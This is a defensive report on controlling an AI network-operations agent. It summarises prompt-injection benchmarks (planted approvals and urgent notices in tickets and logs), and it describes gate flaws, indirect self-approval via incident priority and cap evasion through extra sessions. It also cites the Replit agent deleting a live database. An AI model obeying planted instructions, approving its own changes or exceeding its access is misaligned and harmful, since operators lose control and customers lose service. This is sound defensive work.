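Shayoni and colleagues wrote 130 scenarios. Each gives the model a legitimate task and one piece of material, such as a ticket note, a firewall log or a chat message.

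- 40 scenarios are ordinary faults with no attack.
- 40 contain a blunt instruction, for example to ignore policy and apply a change at once.
- 40 contain something more plausible, such as a fake manager's approval, an urgent notice from a vendor or an altered runbook.
- In the remaining 10, a configuration change has genuine approval and is the right response.

The model chooses one of six mock tools. Four of them read measurements, logs, the runbook and the network map, respectively. The other two open an incident ticket and apply a configuration change. Applying a configuration change without approval counts as unsafe, and reading the network map also counts as unsafe in some scenarios.

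Three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each received the 80 attack scenarios and the 10 approved changes, for a total of 240 attack cases and 30 approved-change cases.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Blunt attacks | Plausible attacks | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 67.5% | 97.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 13.4% | 37.8% | 30 of 30 |
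| Safety instructions repeated after the material | 21.7% | 10.8% | 32.5% | Not tested |
| Markers around the untrusted material | 18.3% | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| A second model call as judge | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| Static allowlist | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Approval gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

Safety prompts greatly reduced unsafe actions on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Llama's unsafe actions fell from 58.8% to 3.8%, while Qwen's fell only from 96.3% to 63.8%. An operator that tests a prompt on one model and later switches to another can't rely on the earlier result.

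The judge was a second call to the same model. It saw the task and the proposed action but not the planted text, which explains much of its advantage over the prompts. It also didn't see the approval details, so it couldn't verify that a change was approved. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence of how a judge that can read the change record would perform.

Using a model to review an agent's calls would be slower than using fixed code, even if the model made better decisions. *NOMOS* (2026) reports results for a reimplemented policy checker that uses a model to review every call that would change something. In airline customer-service simulations, the checker increased the average running time by 74%, while a fixed-code gate took microseconds.

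The policy that Shayoni and colleagues call a static allowlist is closer to a denylist with one entry, because it blocked the configuration tool everywhere and left the other five tools available. All 12 of its failures were reads of the network map. An allowlist that omitted the map tool would have prevented them, but if it also omitted the configuration tool, it would still have blocked every approved change.

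The gate's result of 0 in 240 follows almost directly from its design, because the gate refuses changes without a valid approval and none of the attack scenarios had one. The result shows that the code worked as intended, but zero failures in a sample doesn't mean the true rate is zero. The gate also let all 30 approved changes through, which is more informative. In a separate test of its logic, it accepted 10 valid requests and refused 90 in which one or two details, such as the device or the patch, were wrong.

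The gate also scored 99.2% for useful actions under attack, but much of that score came from its fallback, which was to fetch logs when it refused a change. Those log requests could count as useful actions.

#### What the test leaves out

Each scenario ends after one action, whereas a real agent takes many steps. A harmless log request early on could return planted text that influences a change ten steps later. The scenarios are also synthetic, and the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026.

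The most important assumption is that the attacker can write to tickets and logs but can't alter the change record. If an attacker can mark a record as approved, the gate will allow the change. An inspector therefore has to examine the change system as carefully as the gate.

With no defence, 77% of the models' outputs needed repairs before the test could use them, often because the model had written a device identifier or argument name in a non-standard form. Production systems make similar repairs. If software corrects the device name after the gate has checked it, the tool server may connect to a device that the gate never compared with the record.

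#### Stronger models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of NetInjectBench on stronger models. More general tests suggest that these models resist crude attacks much better but remain vulnerable to subtle ones.

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Planted instructions to do something unrelated to the task succeeded in 0% to 2.2% of single attempts, depending on the model. Planted instructions that only changed a detail of the task, such as one argument in a tool call, succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4%. The two kinds of attack had different success criteria, so the gap is approximate.

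At Tarnbrook, the equivalent would be a ticket that leads the agent to apply the right template to a neighbouring customer's port. An argument allowlist would permit this because the neighbour's port is on the list, but the gate would block it, provided the record names the port and the gate checks it.

Newer models aren't reliably safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that planted instructions compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 but 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls in 16.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2, even though its written answers were safer. A supplier's model upgrade is therefore no reason to relax the approval gate.

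#### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A gate that examines one request at a time can miss harm spread over several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with NetInjectBench's, gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file using a permitted tool and to a permitted recipient. With Tarnbrook's undocumented tools, an agent could similarly have read a full configuration and then posted it in a ticket.

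Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data each file came from and compares the combined effect with the user's restriction. Blocking actions it flagged cut unsafe results in 120 attack runs from 52 to 6 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The monitor detected 86% of multi-step violations with complete logs, but 64% when some logs were missing.

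### Where the rule runs and who can edit it

The inspector first finds the program that enforces the rule. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for a rule that exists only in the model's prompt, and advises against it wherever a program could apply the rule.

Even a real rule engine can behave differently from what its settings suggest. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes the rules for its SRE Agent, which works on cloud systems. An administrator can mark tools as "deny", "allow" or "ask", and the agent's software checks the rules in that order. An inspector reading only the list of rules could be wrong about several things:

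- "Ask" pauses for a person only in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, the software approves the request automatically.
- A tool that matches no rule falls back to other settings, and if none of those requires approval, it runs.
- Any user can add an "allow" rule for one conversation, which takes priority over an administrator's "ask".
- An administrator can write a script, called a hook, whose "allow" overrides even a "deny". The software logs each override.

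These rules behave mainly as a denylist. An administrator can't create an allowlist by denying every tool and then allowing a few, because "deny" overrides "allow". The closest equivalent is to set every tool to "ask", allow the few safe ones and keep the agent in Review mode. Even then, any user could skip the approval for a tool in their own conversation. Microsoft documents this behavior, and the conversation-level rule can legitimately give an on-call engineer a temporary override. But an inspector who saw "ask" beside a tool and didn't check the mode might wrongly record that a human must approve its use.

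At Tarnbrook, the inspector should ask for the rules now in force, a list of the people and programs that can edit them, and the history of edits. The agent's own account must not be on that list. The rules may be in a file that the agent could change with a built-in shell, so someone should try to edit the file from the agent's account. An engineer who can edit the allowlist can also approve their own shortcut, so a second person should review each edit.

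#### Whether the agent can write to the change record

Many operators will want the agent to draft change records to save engineers time. Drafting is safe if the agent can't approve a record or edit it after approval. The inspector should have someone use the agent's credential for the change system to try three things on test records: set a record's status to "approved", change the device on a record that an engineer has approved, and extend that record's maintenance window. All three should fail. If a person edits an approved record, its status should return to "draft".

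An agent may also be able to get approval indirectly. Suppose Tarnbrook's change system automatically approves any change linked to a top-priority incident, and the agent can set an incident's priority. The agent can then approve its own changes without writing to the approval field. The inspector should ask for every automatic approval rule and check whether the agent can write to any field those rules use.

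### One approval that works on two switches

Tarnbrook's gate has a common fault. It can allow a request for a different device from the one approved. An engineer approves the template `business-1g` for port 14 on one lab switch. The inspector then asks a member of staff to send the same request with a second lab switch as the device, and the gate allows it.

In the code, the gate checks the record's status, window, tool and template, but not the device. Engineers enter the device in a free-text box on Tarnbrook's change form, sometimes as a name and sometimes as "the Ashford switch". The programmer couldn't reliably compare that text with the request, so he or she left the check out. As a result, the gate lets one approval cover all 1,200 access switches during each maintenance window.

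If Tarnbrook enabled `agent-link` only on the switch with the open ticket, the credential would still block the change. But the inspector should record the gate's fault separately, because someone could later widen the account's permissions. To repair the gate, Tarnbrook needs to replace the free-text box with a field that takes the device's inventory identifier, and then add the missing comparison.

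The test worked because only the device was wrong. If the request had also carried an expired window, the gate would have refused it for that reason and hidden the fault. A basic set of tests therefore starts with a valid request and changes one detail at a time:

| Request to a lab switch | Correct result | If the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | Change runs | The gate blocks legitimate work |
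| Record not yet approved | Refuse | A draft is enough to authorise a change |
| Maintenance window closed | Refuse | Old approvals still work |
| No change number | Refuse | The agent can skip approval |
| Different tool | Refuse | Approval for a port reset permits a template change |
| Different switch | Refuse | One approval works on every switch |
| Different port on the same switch | Refuse | The agent can change another customer's connection |
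| One setting altered in the template | Refuse | The gate compares names, not contents |
| The valid request, sent a second time | Refuse | One approval permits repeated changes |

The first row is easy to forget, but it is the only one that a gate refusing every action would fail. The static allowlist in NetInjectBench was nearly such a gate.

Tarnbrook may already have automated tests for its gate, and the inspector should find out whether they would have caught this. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, and recommends mutation tests, in which someone deliberately breaks a rule to see whether the tests fail. Here, a programmer would repair the gate, delete the device comparison from a lab copy and run the tests on that copy. If they all still passed, they would not catch a later update that removed the comparison.

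The log should contain enough detail to reconstruct each approval. *Guarded Commits* points out that an entry stating that Alice approved doesn't identify what she approved. In *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed control scheme for company agents, the system writes a receipt that includes the incident, policy, tool and approver. For a network change, the receipt should also identify the device and the exact patch.

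### Whether reviewers read what they approve

An approval gate can confirm that an engineer approved a change, but not that the engineer looked at it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of those reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, with some reports in both groups.

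The information on the approval screen makes a considerable difference. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
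| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the difference between the last two screens could be zero. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The volunteers were unpaid and weren't reviewing their own network, so engineers at Tarnbrook might do better. But engineers rarely see a bad request, which could make them less alert.

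If Tarnbrook's screen shows only "Agent requests `apply_template`. Approve?", it resembles the first row. The screen should show the switch, the port, the affected customer, the current and proposed settings side by side, and the ticket that led to the request. The gate's software should collect these facts from the network and the change record, because the agent's summary could repeat whatever misled the agent.

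#### Too many requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. Its results come from modelling, not observation of people, but the review time is easy to calculate. At 33 seconds each, Tarnbrook's 20 repairs a day would take 11 minutes to review. Five hundred would take more than four and a half hours, and few engineers would read the last hundred as carefully as the first.

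There is some evidence that people scrutinize agents' work less as they gain experience reviewing it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earliest and latest tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and don't claim to have shown the cause.

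They suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. An inspector can start with the approval log, checking how many requests each engineer handled and refused, how long each request was open, and whether approvals came in batches. This evidence is not conclusive, because an experienced engineer may need only five seconds for a routine port reset, and 2,000 approvals without a refusal could mean either that the agent is very good or that nobody is reading its requests.

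Planted errors help to distinguish the two. With management's agreement, someone adds a few faulty requests to the normal queue, such as one with a template that doesn't match the customer's service. They make sure these requests can only run on lab switches. If several engineers approve them, Tarnbrook needs a better screen or fewer requests.

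## Operational limits, rollback and stopping the agent

Suppose Tarnbrook repairs its gate and lets the monitoring system open a change record for any port that raises an alarm. A faulty update then makes the monitoring system report errors on 600 healthy ports. It opens a valid record for each port, the agent requests all 600 resets, and the gate allows them because each request matches its record. Without an operational limit, 600 customers lose their connections. A cap of 20 changes an hour would limit this to 20 customers in the first hour, giving an engineer time to notice the fault.

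### Six limits and their counters

For each limit, the inspector needs to know where the counter is, what resets it and what the software does when the agent reaches the limit. Tarnbrook's approved configuration specifies the following:

| Limit | Value | Location of the counter | What resets it | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per hour | 20 | Tool server | Each change drops out of the count after 60 minutes | Refuse and alert an engineer |
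| Devices per change | 1 switch | None; the tool server checks each request | Nothing to reset | Refuse |
| Simultaneous changes | 1 per redundant pair, 5 per region | Change system | Confirmation or rollback of a change | Hold for five minutes, then refuse |
| Maintenance window | 30 minutes from the alarm | Change record | Only a new record | Refuse |
| Tool calls and time | 40 calls and 20 minutes per run | Software around the model | A new run | End the run and open a ticket |
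| Retries | 2 repairs per port per day | Tool server | An engineer's review of the port | Leave the port to an engineer |

#### The hourly cap

The running tool server doesn't match the first row. It counts changes separately for each session (a connection from the agent's software), and the agent can open 10 sessions at once, so the real cap is 10 × 20 = 200 changes an hour.

The settings file sets a cap of 20 changes, but the server counts each session separately, so the agent can exceed the cap by opening another session. A test within one session misses this fault because the server still refuses the 21st change. To expose it, a tester can lower the cap on the lab server to 2, make two changes, then open a second session with the same token and attempt a third change, which the server should refuse. Tarnbrook needs a single counter tied to the agent's identity and shared by all its sessions.

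A shared counter can still fail in several ways:

- If the counter is only in memory, restarting the server sets it back to zero.
- If it resets on the hour, the agent can make 20 changes at 12:59 and another 20 at 13:00.
- Two requests that arrive together may both read a count of 19 and both go through. The server has to check and increase the count in one step.
- If the server queues excess requests, it may later release them all at once, some for faults that have already cleared.
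- If rollbacks count towards the cap, the agent may be unable to undo its 20th change. The server should count them separately.

#### Scope and timing

A cap on devices per change counts the devices the agent touches, which may be far fewer than the number affected. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) describes a failure on the US air traffic network on 13 November 2026 that shows how large the difference can be. The network contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and did not mention an AI agent. Moving one circuit from copper to fibre made the problem worse, and messages flooded the network. Instability spread to 17 of the 22 en route control centres, and air traffic did not resume for almost five hours.

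For this reason, Tarnbrook should also cap the number of customers a change can affect, as Bilal and colleagues propose in one of their example gate conditions. They also suggest a risk score for each change:

Risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ and refuses changes that score above a threshold. Because the score is a sum, a familiar, well-tested change could pass despite a very large blast radius. A fixed cap on the number of customers a change can affect avoids this and is easier to inspect.

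The limit on simultaneous changes protects redundant pairs, in which two devices back each other up. It has to count engineers' work as well as the agent's, or the agent might reset one switch while an engineer has the other out of service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes a related failure on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email service's gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but it exposed a hidden software defect that made servers unresponsive. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) also lists automated failover as a contributor.

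If the agent starts a change in minute 25 of a 30-minute maintenance window and the switch waits 10 minutes before keeping or reversing it, the switch could reverse the change after the window has closed. Tarnbrook's gate should therefore block new changes after minute 20.

A retry cap can prevent harm that the hourly cap misses. If a damaged cable triggers an alarm every 10 minutes and the agent resets the port each time, it makes only six changes an hour but interrupts the customer 48 times in an eight-hour night. Every alarm starts a new run, so a cap that resets with each run won't prevent this, and the server has to count resets on each port across runs.

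### Budgets and stop rules within a run

Bilal and colleagues express the budgets for tool calls, text and time as three sums over the n steps of a run:

Σ c(τᵢ) ≤ B_tool  Σ ℓᵢ ≤ B_tok  Σ Δtᵢ ≤ B_time

Here c(τᵢ) is the number of budget units used by the tool call at step i, ℓᵢ is the number of tokens the model processes at that step, and Δtᵢ is the time the step takes. If reading a counter uses 1 unit and sending a probe uses 5, a budget of 40 units allows 40 readings or eight probes.

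In the proposed procedure, the software increases the counters and checks the budget before it runs each call, so a call that would exceed it never runs. A refused action ends the run at once and passes the case to a person, so the agent can't keep asking for a forbidden change in the same run.

They also list conditions that should end a run:

- The run has used up a budget.
- Required evidence is missing.
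- A gate has refused an action.
- Observations repeatedly contradict each other.
- The evidence can't distinguish between possible causes.
- The agent requests something beyond its level of authority.

The run then ends with a rollback or a handover to a person, along with the record of tool calls. Software can easily detect a spent budget or a refused action. Contradictory or ambiguous evidence is harder to detect, and a rule to stop on such evidence is only an instruction if the model alone decides when it applies. Tarnbrook could make the rule checkable by ending the run when two readings of the same port, taken a minute apart, disagree three times.

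Even with budgets, a run might never end. Bilal and colleagues guarantee an end only if the counters never go down, every budget is finite, and the software stops the run when it reaches a budget or retry limit. Their procedure updates the counters only when the agent calls a tool, so a model that keeps returning an empty plan would use up no budget. A timer outside the agent's software solves this, and an inspector can test it with a dummy model that returns nothing.

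### Staged rollout

A staged rollout applies a change to a few devices first and extends it only if they stay healthy. Tarnbrook's agent repairs one port at a time, but it can still spread a bad change. If an engineer releases a faulty version of `business-1g`, the agent will apply that version to every port it repairs, and it may treat every port still on the old version as a mismatch.

Tarnbrook could release a new template version in this order:

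1. Apply it to a lab switch and run the usual tests.
2. Allow the agent to use it on one live switch, then watch for errors for 10 minutes.
3. Extend it to 10 more switches, and wait again.
4. Extend it to another 100, and wait again.
5. Allow it on the remaining 1,089.

If errors rise at any stage, the software stops the rollout and restores the old version on the switches that have the new one. The allowlist can enforce the stages by permitting the new version only on switches in the current stage. If the stages exist only in a procedure document, nothing prevents the agent from skipping them.

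A staged change can still fail after its early stages succeed. L3Harris had completed more than 70% of its planned move to fibre before the November failure, so the problem had apparently not appeared at earlier sites. The first group should include each type of switch and software version in use.

Some changes can't safely be left half-finished. For example, a private network that links several offices may need matching settings on every router. In *NETCONF Protocol*, Enns (2011) suggests locking all the devices, checking the new settings on each, and restoring all of them if any step fails. Enns considers a complete guarantee across many devices impractical, but says this method leaves fewer and smaller gaps in which something can go wrong. Bilal and colleagues add that safety properties should hold at every intermediate state, not just at the end. Tarnbrook's limit of one switch per change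 prevents its agent from making changes of this kind.

### How a confirmed commit works

NETCONF has an optional feature called confirmed commit. The device applies a change provisionally and reverses it unless it receives a second message in time. The default is 600 seconds. At Tarnbrook, a template change would go like this:

1. The tool server locks the switch's configuration so that nobody else can edit it.
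2. It saves a copy of the current configuration.
3. It loads the new settings into a draft, called the candidate configuration, and the switch validates them.
4. It sends a confirmed commit. The new settings take effect and the timer starts.
5. It checks the port's errors and whether it can still reach the switch.
6. If the checks pass, it sends an ordinary commit, which makes the change permanent. If they fail, it cancels the change or lets the timer run out.
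7. It saves the settings for the next restart, if the switch stores those separately, and releases the lock.

The message in step 4 might look like this, with the timer set to two minutes:

```xml
<commit>
  <confirmed/>
  <confirm-timeout>120</confirm-timeout>
</commit>
```

If the log shows a `<commit>` without `<confirmed/>` at step 4, the change was permanent from the start. The time between the two commits is also worth checking, because some software might send the second immediately without testing anything, which would make the timer useless.

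Several events can occur while the timer is running:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The confirming commit arrives | The change becomes permanent |
| The timer runs out | The switch restores the old configuration |
| The tool server sends `<cancel-commit>` | The switch restores it immediately |
| The session ends | The switch restores it immediately, unless the commit included `<persist>` |
| Another confirmed commit arrives | The timer starts again |

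The last row matters for an agent that retries, because if it sends another confirmed commit every nine minutes, an unconfirmed change can stay in effect indefinitely. Also, if two repairs on one switch are both unconfirmed, confirming the second makes the first permanent too.

The `<persist>` option lets a change survive a lost connection. Enns is inconsistent about what happens when someone forcibly ends a session that used it, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* amends those passages. An inspector should have someone test forcibly ending such a session on each model of switch.

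The default confirmed-commit timer also varies. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives 600 seconds, while YumaWorks' *How to use the confirmed commit procedure in RESTCONF* gives 300 seconds for the company's RESTCONF version, which also requires the persist option.

#### How many changes can be pending

At 200 changes an hour and 600 seconds each, the average number of live, unconfirmed changes is

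200 × 600 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 33

With the approved cap of 20, about three changes would be pending at a time. These figures assume the agent spreads its changes evenly and each one waits the full 600 seconds. If the agent made all 200 changes within ten minutes on different switches, nearly all of them could be pending at once.

Tarnbrook's limit of five simultaneous changes per region is meant to prevent this, but the inspector finds that the change system stops counting a change when the switch accepts it, not when the tool server confirms it. A shorter timer would also help if it left enough time to detect a fault.

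### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores settings. It doesn't reverse everything that happened while the wrong settings were in force.

- A customer who was offline for ten minutes has still lost those ten minutes. A port reset interrupts the connection even if the port returns to its original settings.
- Restarting a device, clearing its sessions or deleting its files isn't a configuration change, so restoring the old configuration doesn't reverse it.
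- Messages may already have spread to other devices, and a password posted in a ticket remains exposed.
- Once the tool server has confirmed a change, the timer no longer applies. Someone has to make a new change from the saved copy.
- A rollback can remove an engineer's unrelated work if the engineer edited the same configuration in the meantime. Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration to prevent this.

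If the agent's account can edit the uplink port through which Tarnbrook manages a switch, the agent could cut the management path, and the tool server could no longer log in to reverse the change. The switch's own timer can restore access without a connection to the tool server, but only if the tool server used a confirmed commit and hadn't already confirmed the change. Otherwise a technician may have to visit the site.

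To test automatic rollback, someone disables the management connection of a lab switch using a two-minute confirmed commit, then checks that the connection returns without help.

There is little published evidence on how well rollback works for network agents, and none of the systems that Bilal and colleagues reviewed had an independently assessed rollback mechanism.

### Stopping the agent

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts an incident in which agents make a fault worse and keep trying repairs while engineers fight them for control. A stop control has to handle this situation, so it must work without the agent's cooperation.

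Halting the agent requires the tool server to refuse new calls from every session and discard queued ones, and the monitoring system to stop launching new runs. Ending the agent's process isn't enough, because the tool server may finish a call it has already accepted, and sub-agents and automation jobs that the agent started may continue.

To revoke the agent's credentials, Tarnbrook disables `agent-link`, cancels the agent's tokens and closes its open sessions on the switches. Disabling an account may leave existing sessions open, so the staff have to check each switch.

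Someone needs a list of every change that is applied but unconfirmed, and must decide whether to keep or reverse each one. With 33 pending, an engineer would have less than ten minutes to decide on them all. It is more realistic to let them all revert and then look for customers whose repairs were undone.

The order in which staff halt the agent and revoke its credentials matters because closing a session immediately reverses its unconfirmed changes, unless the commit used `<persist>`. If staff suspect an attack, they should revoke the credentials first and accept the reversals. If the agent is merely repeating a bad repair, they can halt it and keep the good changes. To confirm or cancel a persistent change from another session, staff need the identifier that the tool server created for it, so the server should record that identifier where they can reach it.

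The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to do similar work by hand after its November failure. MPR News' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026) reports that the agency paused further installations and turned off the Juniper routers already installed. A pause alone would have left those routers running.

An inspector can ask staff to use the stop control in the lab while one change is unconfirmed, another is queued and a third run is still collecting evidence. The inspector records the time of the last command any switch accepts, then checks the configuration of every switch involved. The on-call engineer should perform the test, because the agent may need to be stopped at night, when the control's developer may not be available.

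### Urgent repairs and the November 2026 outages

Engineers may object that limits slow urgent work. At 20 changes an hour, changing all 1,200 switches would take 60 hours. If attackers were already exploiting a flaw in those switches, the delay could do more harm than a failed change.

The objection has become stronger as AI tools find more software flaws. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He still thinks patching has to continue, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses.

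That month also showed the risk of rushing patches. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to an outage at the National Security Agency and to several at banks. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a similar explanation, also based on reports of what the banks and the agency had said.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug" and quotes a data scientist who says nobody has fully explained the outages. The month's two best-documented failures weren't attributed to security patches. Microsoft identified a hidden defect, and in ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026), the head of the FAA blamed the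 way a router was installed. None of these accounts attributes an outage to an AI agent operating a network, though AI was reported to have found flaws that people then rushed to fix.

These cases are therefore weak evidence about agents, but they support testing a change on a few systems first, even when it is urgent. The staged rollout described above adds only 30 minutes of waiting before the change can reach the last 1,089 switches. Most of the 60 hours comes from the hourly cap, which Tarnbrook set for routine repairs.

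Tarnbrook could keep that cap and have engineers handle urgent changes to the whole network. If it wants the agent to help, a named manager could raise the cap for one specified change, and the increase would expire automatically after a few hours. The stages, the protection for redundant pairs and the confirmation timer should stay in force. The agent must not be able to approve its own request for a higher cap.

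The inspector should read the log of these exceptions and check that the cap returned to 20 after each one. If managers raise the cap every week, either the normal cap is too low for the work or staff are using the emergency procedure to avoid it.

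## Separating test from production

The limits, gates and credentials described so far protect Tarnbrook's live network from its live agent. Testers run a second copy of the agent in the lab. To get through a hundred trials in an afternoon, they switch off its approval gate and raise its hourly cap. They also plant hostile instructions in its tickets to see whether it follows them. This is reasonable as long as the test agent can reach only the 12 lab devices, but with access to the live network it would be more dangerous than the live agent.

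Environment separation means using technical barriers to keep a test system from reaching or changing the live network. This is harder for the kinds of test environment that need live data.

### Four kinds of test environment

**Emulated devices** are software versions of routers and switches that run on ordinary servers. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. Emulators built from containers (lightweight isolated programs) make it easy to rebuild the same network and inject faults by script. Platforms built from virtual machines are less convenient for this but run the manufacturer's own software. The researchers used containers and had to translate five networks from public practitioner labs to run in them. The manufacturers' commands and access lists have no one-to-one equivalent in the emulator's Linux software, so a template that works there could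 still fail on a real switch.

Emulation is best for measuring an agent's decisions over many trials. *NetConfArena* (2026), for example, uses an emulator to score network-configuration agents on task success and on how reliably they execute the work.

**A physical lab** has real equipment, so it can show whether a particular switch model reverses an unconfirmed change when the timer runs out. It can't show much about scale, and if Tarnbrook's live network has five switch models and its lab has two, the results cover only those two.

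A **digital twin** is a model of the live network built from live data. *Aether* (2026), a system for checking network changes, periodically loads measurements from the production network into a map of its devices and connections. Agents then test snapshots of the current network and of the network as it would be after the change. These tests can show that a change would cut off a town, which tests on 12 lab devices can't. They will miss anything that has changed since the last snapshot and any software defect that the model doesn't include.

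In **shadow running**, the agent receives real alarms and can read real data, but its proposals aren't carried out. Engineers repair the faults as usual and later compare their repairs with the agent's proposals. Zhang and colleagues divide outputs into those that are advisory, those that need human approval and those that run automatically. All of a shadow agent's outputs are advisory. Shadow running tests the agent on real faults, but can't show what its repairs would have done.

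A digital copy and a shadow agent both need data from the live network. The safest arrangement is a one-way export, in which a live system sends data to a separate store and the test system reads it there. If the test agent logs in to live switches to collect the data, it has a path into the live network.

### Six paths from the lab to the live network

The inspector pairs each configuration check with a negative test. Someone runs the test from inside the lab, and every attempt should fail.

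| Path | Configuration check | Negative test from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Shared management routes | Read the routes and network interfaces of every lab machine, and the firewall rules around the lab | Try to connect to a live switch's management address, stopping before login |
| Shared secret store | List every secret that the lab's accounts may read | Request a dummy secret stored beside the live ones |
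| One tool server for both | Find the setting that selects the lab or the live network, and who can change it | Use the test agent's token to request a harmless reading from a live switch |
| Inventory with live addresses | Compare every address in the lab inventory with the live address ranges | Ask a lab tool for the status of a switch that exists only in the live network |
| Build pipelines | List the jobs that the test project can start, where they run and which credentials they use | Start a job that does nothing, but request the machine that deploys to the live network |
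| Outbound internet access | Read the outbound rules, including those for proxies and software download services | Try to reach an outside server owned by the operator, by address and by name |

The tester should use the same machines and accounts as the test agent and its tool server, because a failed connection from the tester's own laptop is not evidence about the tool server's routes. A test can also fail because the switch was off or someone mistyped its address. To rule this out, the tester uses the same program to connect to a lab switch, and a colleague connects to the live switch from an authorised machine. Both connections should succeed.

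Testing only one port or address type can miss a route from the lab to production. A firewall that blocks SSH on port 22 may still allow NETCONF on port 830 or HTTPS on port 443. It may also block IPv4 traffic but not IPv6. If the lab can reach a live controller, an agent in the lab can change live switches without connecting to them directly.

Copying the live network's addresses into the lab creates another risk. If an emulated switch has the same address as the real one and the emulator stops, a lab machine with a route to the live network might send its next command to the real switch. Tarnbrook can avoid this by choosing lab addresses that the live network doesn't use.

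If the operator manages its equipment through a supplier's cloud service, a test agent with internet access and a valid key could change live devices even with every internal route closed. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which is about coding agents, treats outbound network controls as mandatory. It also recommends limiting the sandbox's DNS lookups to trusted servers, because an agent can leak data in the lookups.

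### What the inspector finds in Tarnbrook's lab

Tarnbrook has separate tool servers for its lab and its live network, and the network diagram shows no connection between them. The routing table on the lab's tool server includes this line:

```text
10.20.0.0/16 via 10.99.0.1 dev eth1
```

Addresses beginning 10.20 belong to the live management network. Eighteen months ago, an engineer added a second network interface (`eth1`) to copy configurations from live switches into the lab. The job took a weekend, but nobody removed the interface. A staff member who tries to connect from the server to a live access switch gets a login prompt.

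The lab server also reads the same secret store as the live one. Its account is allowed to read everything in a folder called `network`, and the request for the dummy secret succeeds. The folder also contains the password for the emergency account that engineers use when the central login server is down. That account works on all 1,240 live devices. The test agent therefore has far wider effective permissions than the live agent, which can make two kinds of change on one switch while a ticket is open.

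The lab inventory lists only the 12 lab devices, so the narrow tools can't select a live switch. But testers sometimes enable both a free-text command tool and a built-in shell on the server, and either could use the route and the password to reach one.

Removing either the route or the access to the secrets would block this login, but Tarnbrook should remove both. An attacker could still use an open route to exploit a flaw in a switch's login software, and a test agent that can read the password could still reveal it in a transcript. Tarnbrook should also change the emergency password and check the store's log to see whether the lab server ever read the old one.

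Regular rebuilding helps prevent such leftovers. NVIDIA recommends creating a new sandbox for each task or destroying and recreating the sandbox on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines. A rebuild would have removed the forgotten interface, unless someone had also added it to the script that builds the lab.

### The Replit database deletion, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from a user's description. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an app when it deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

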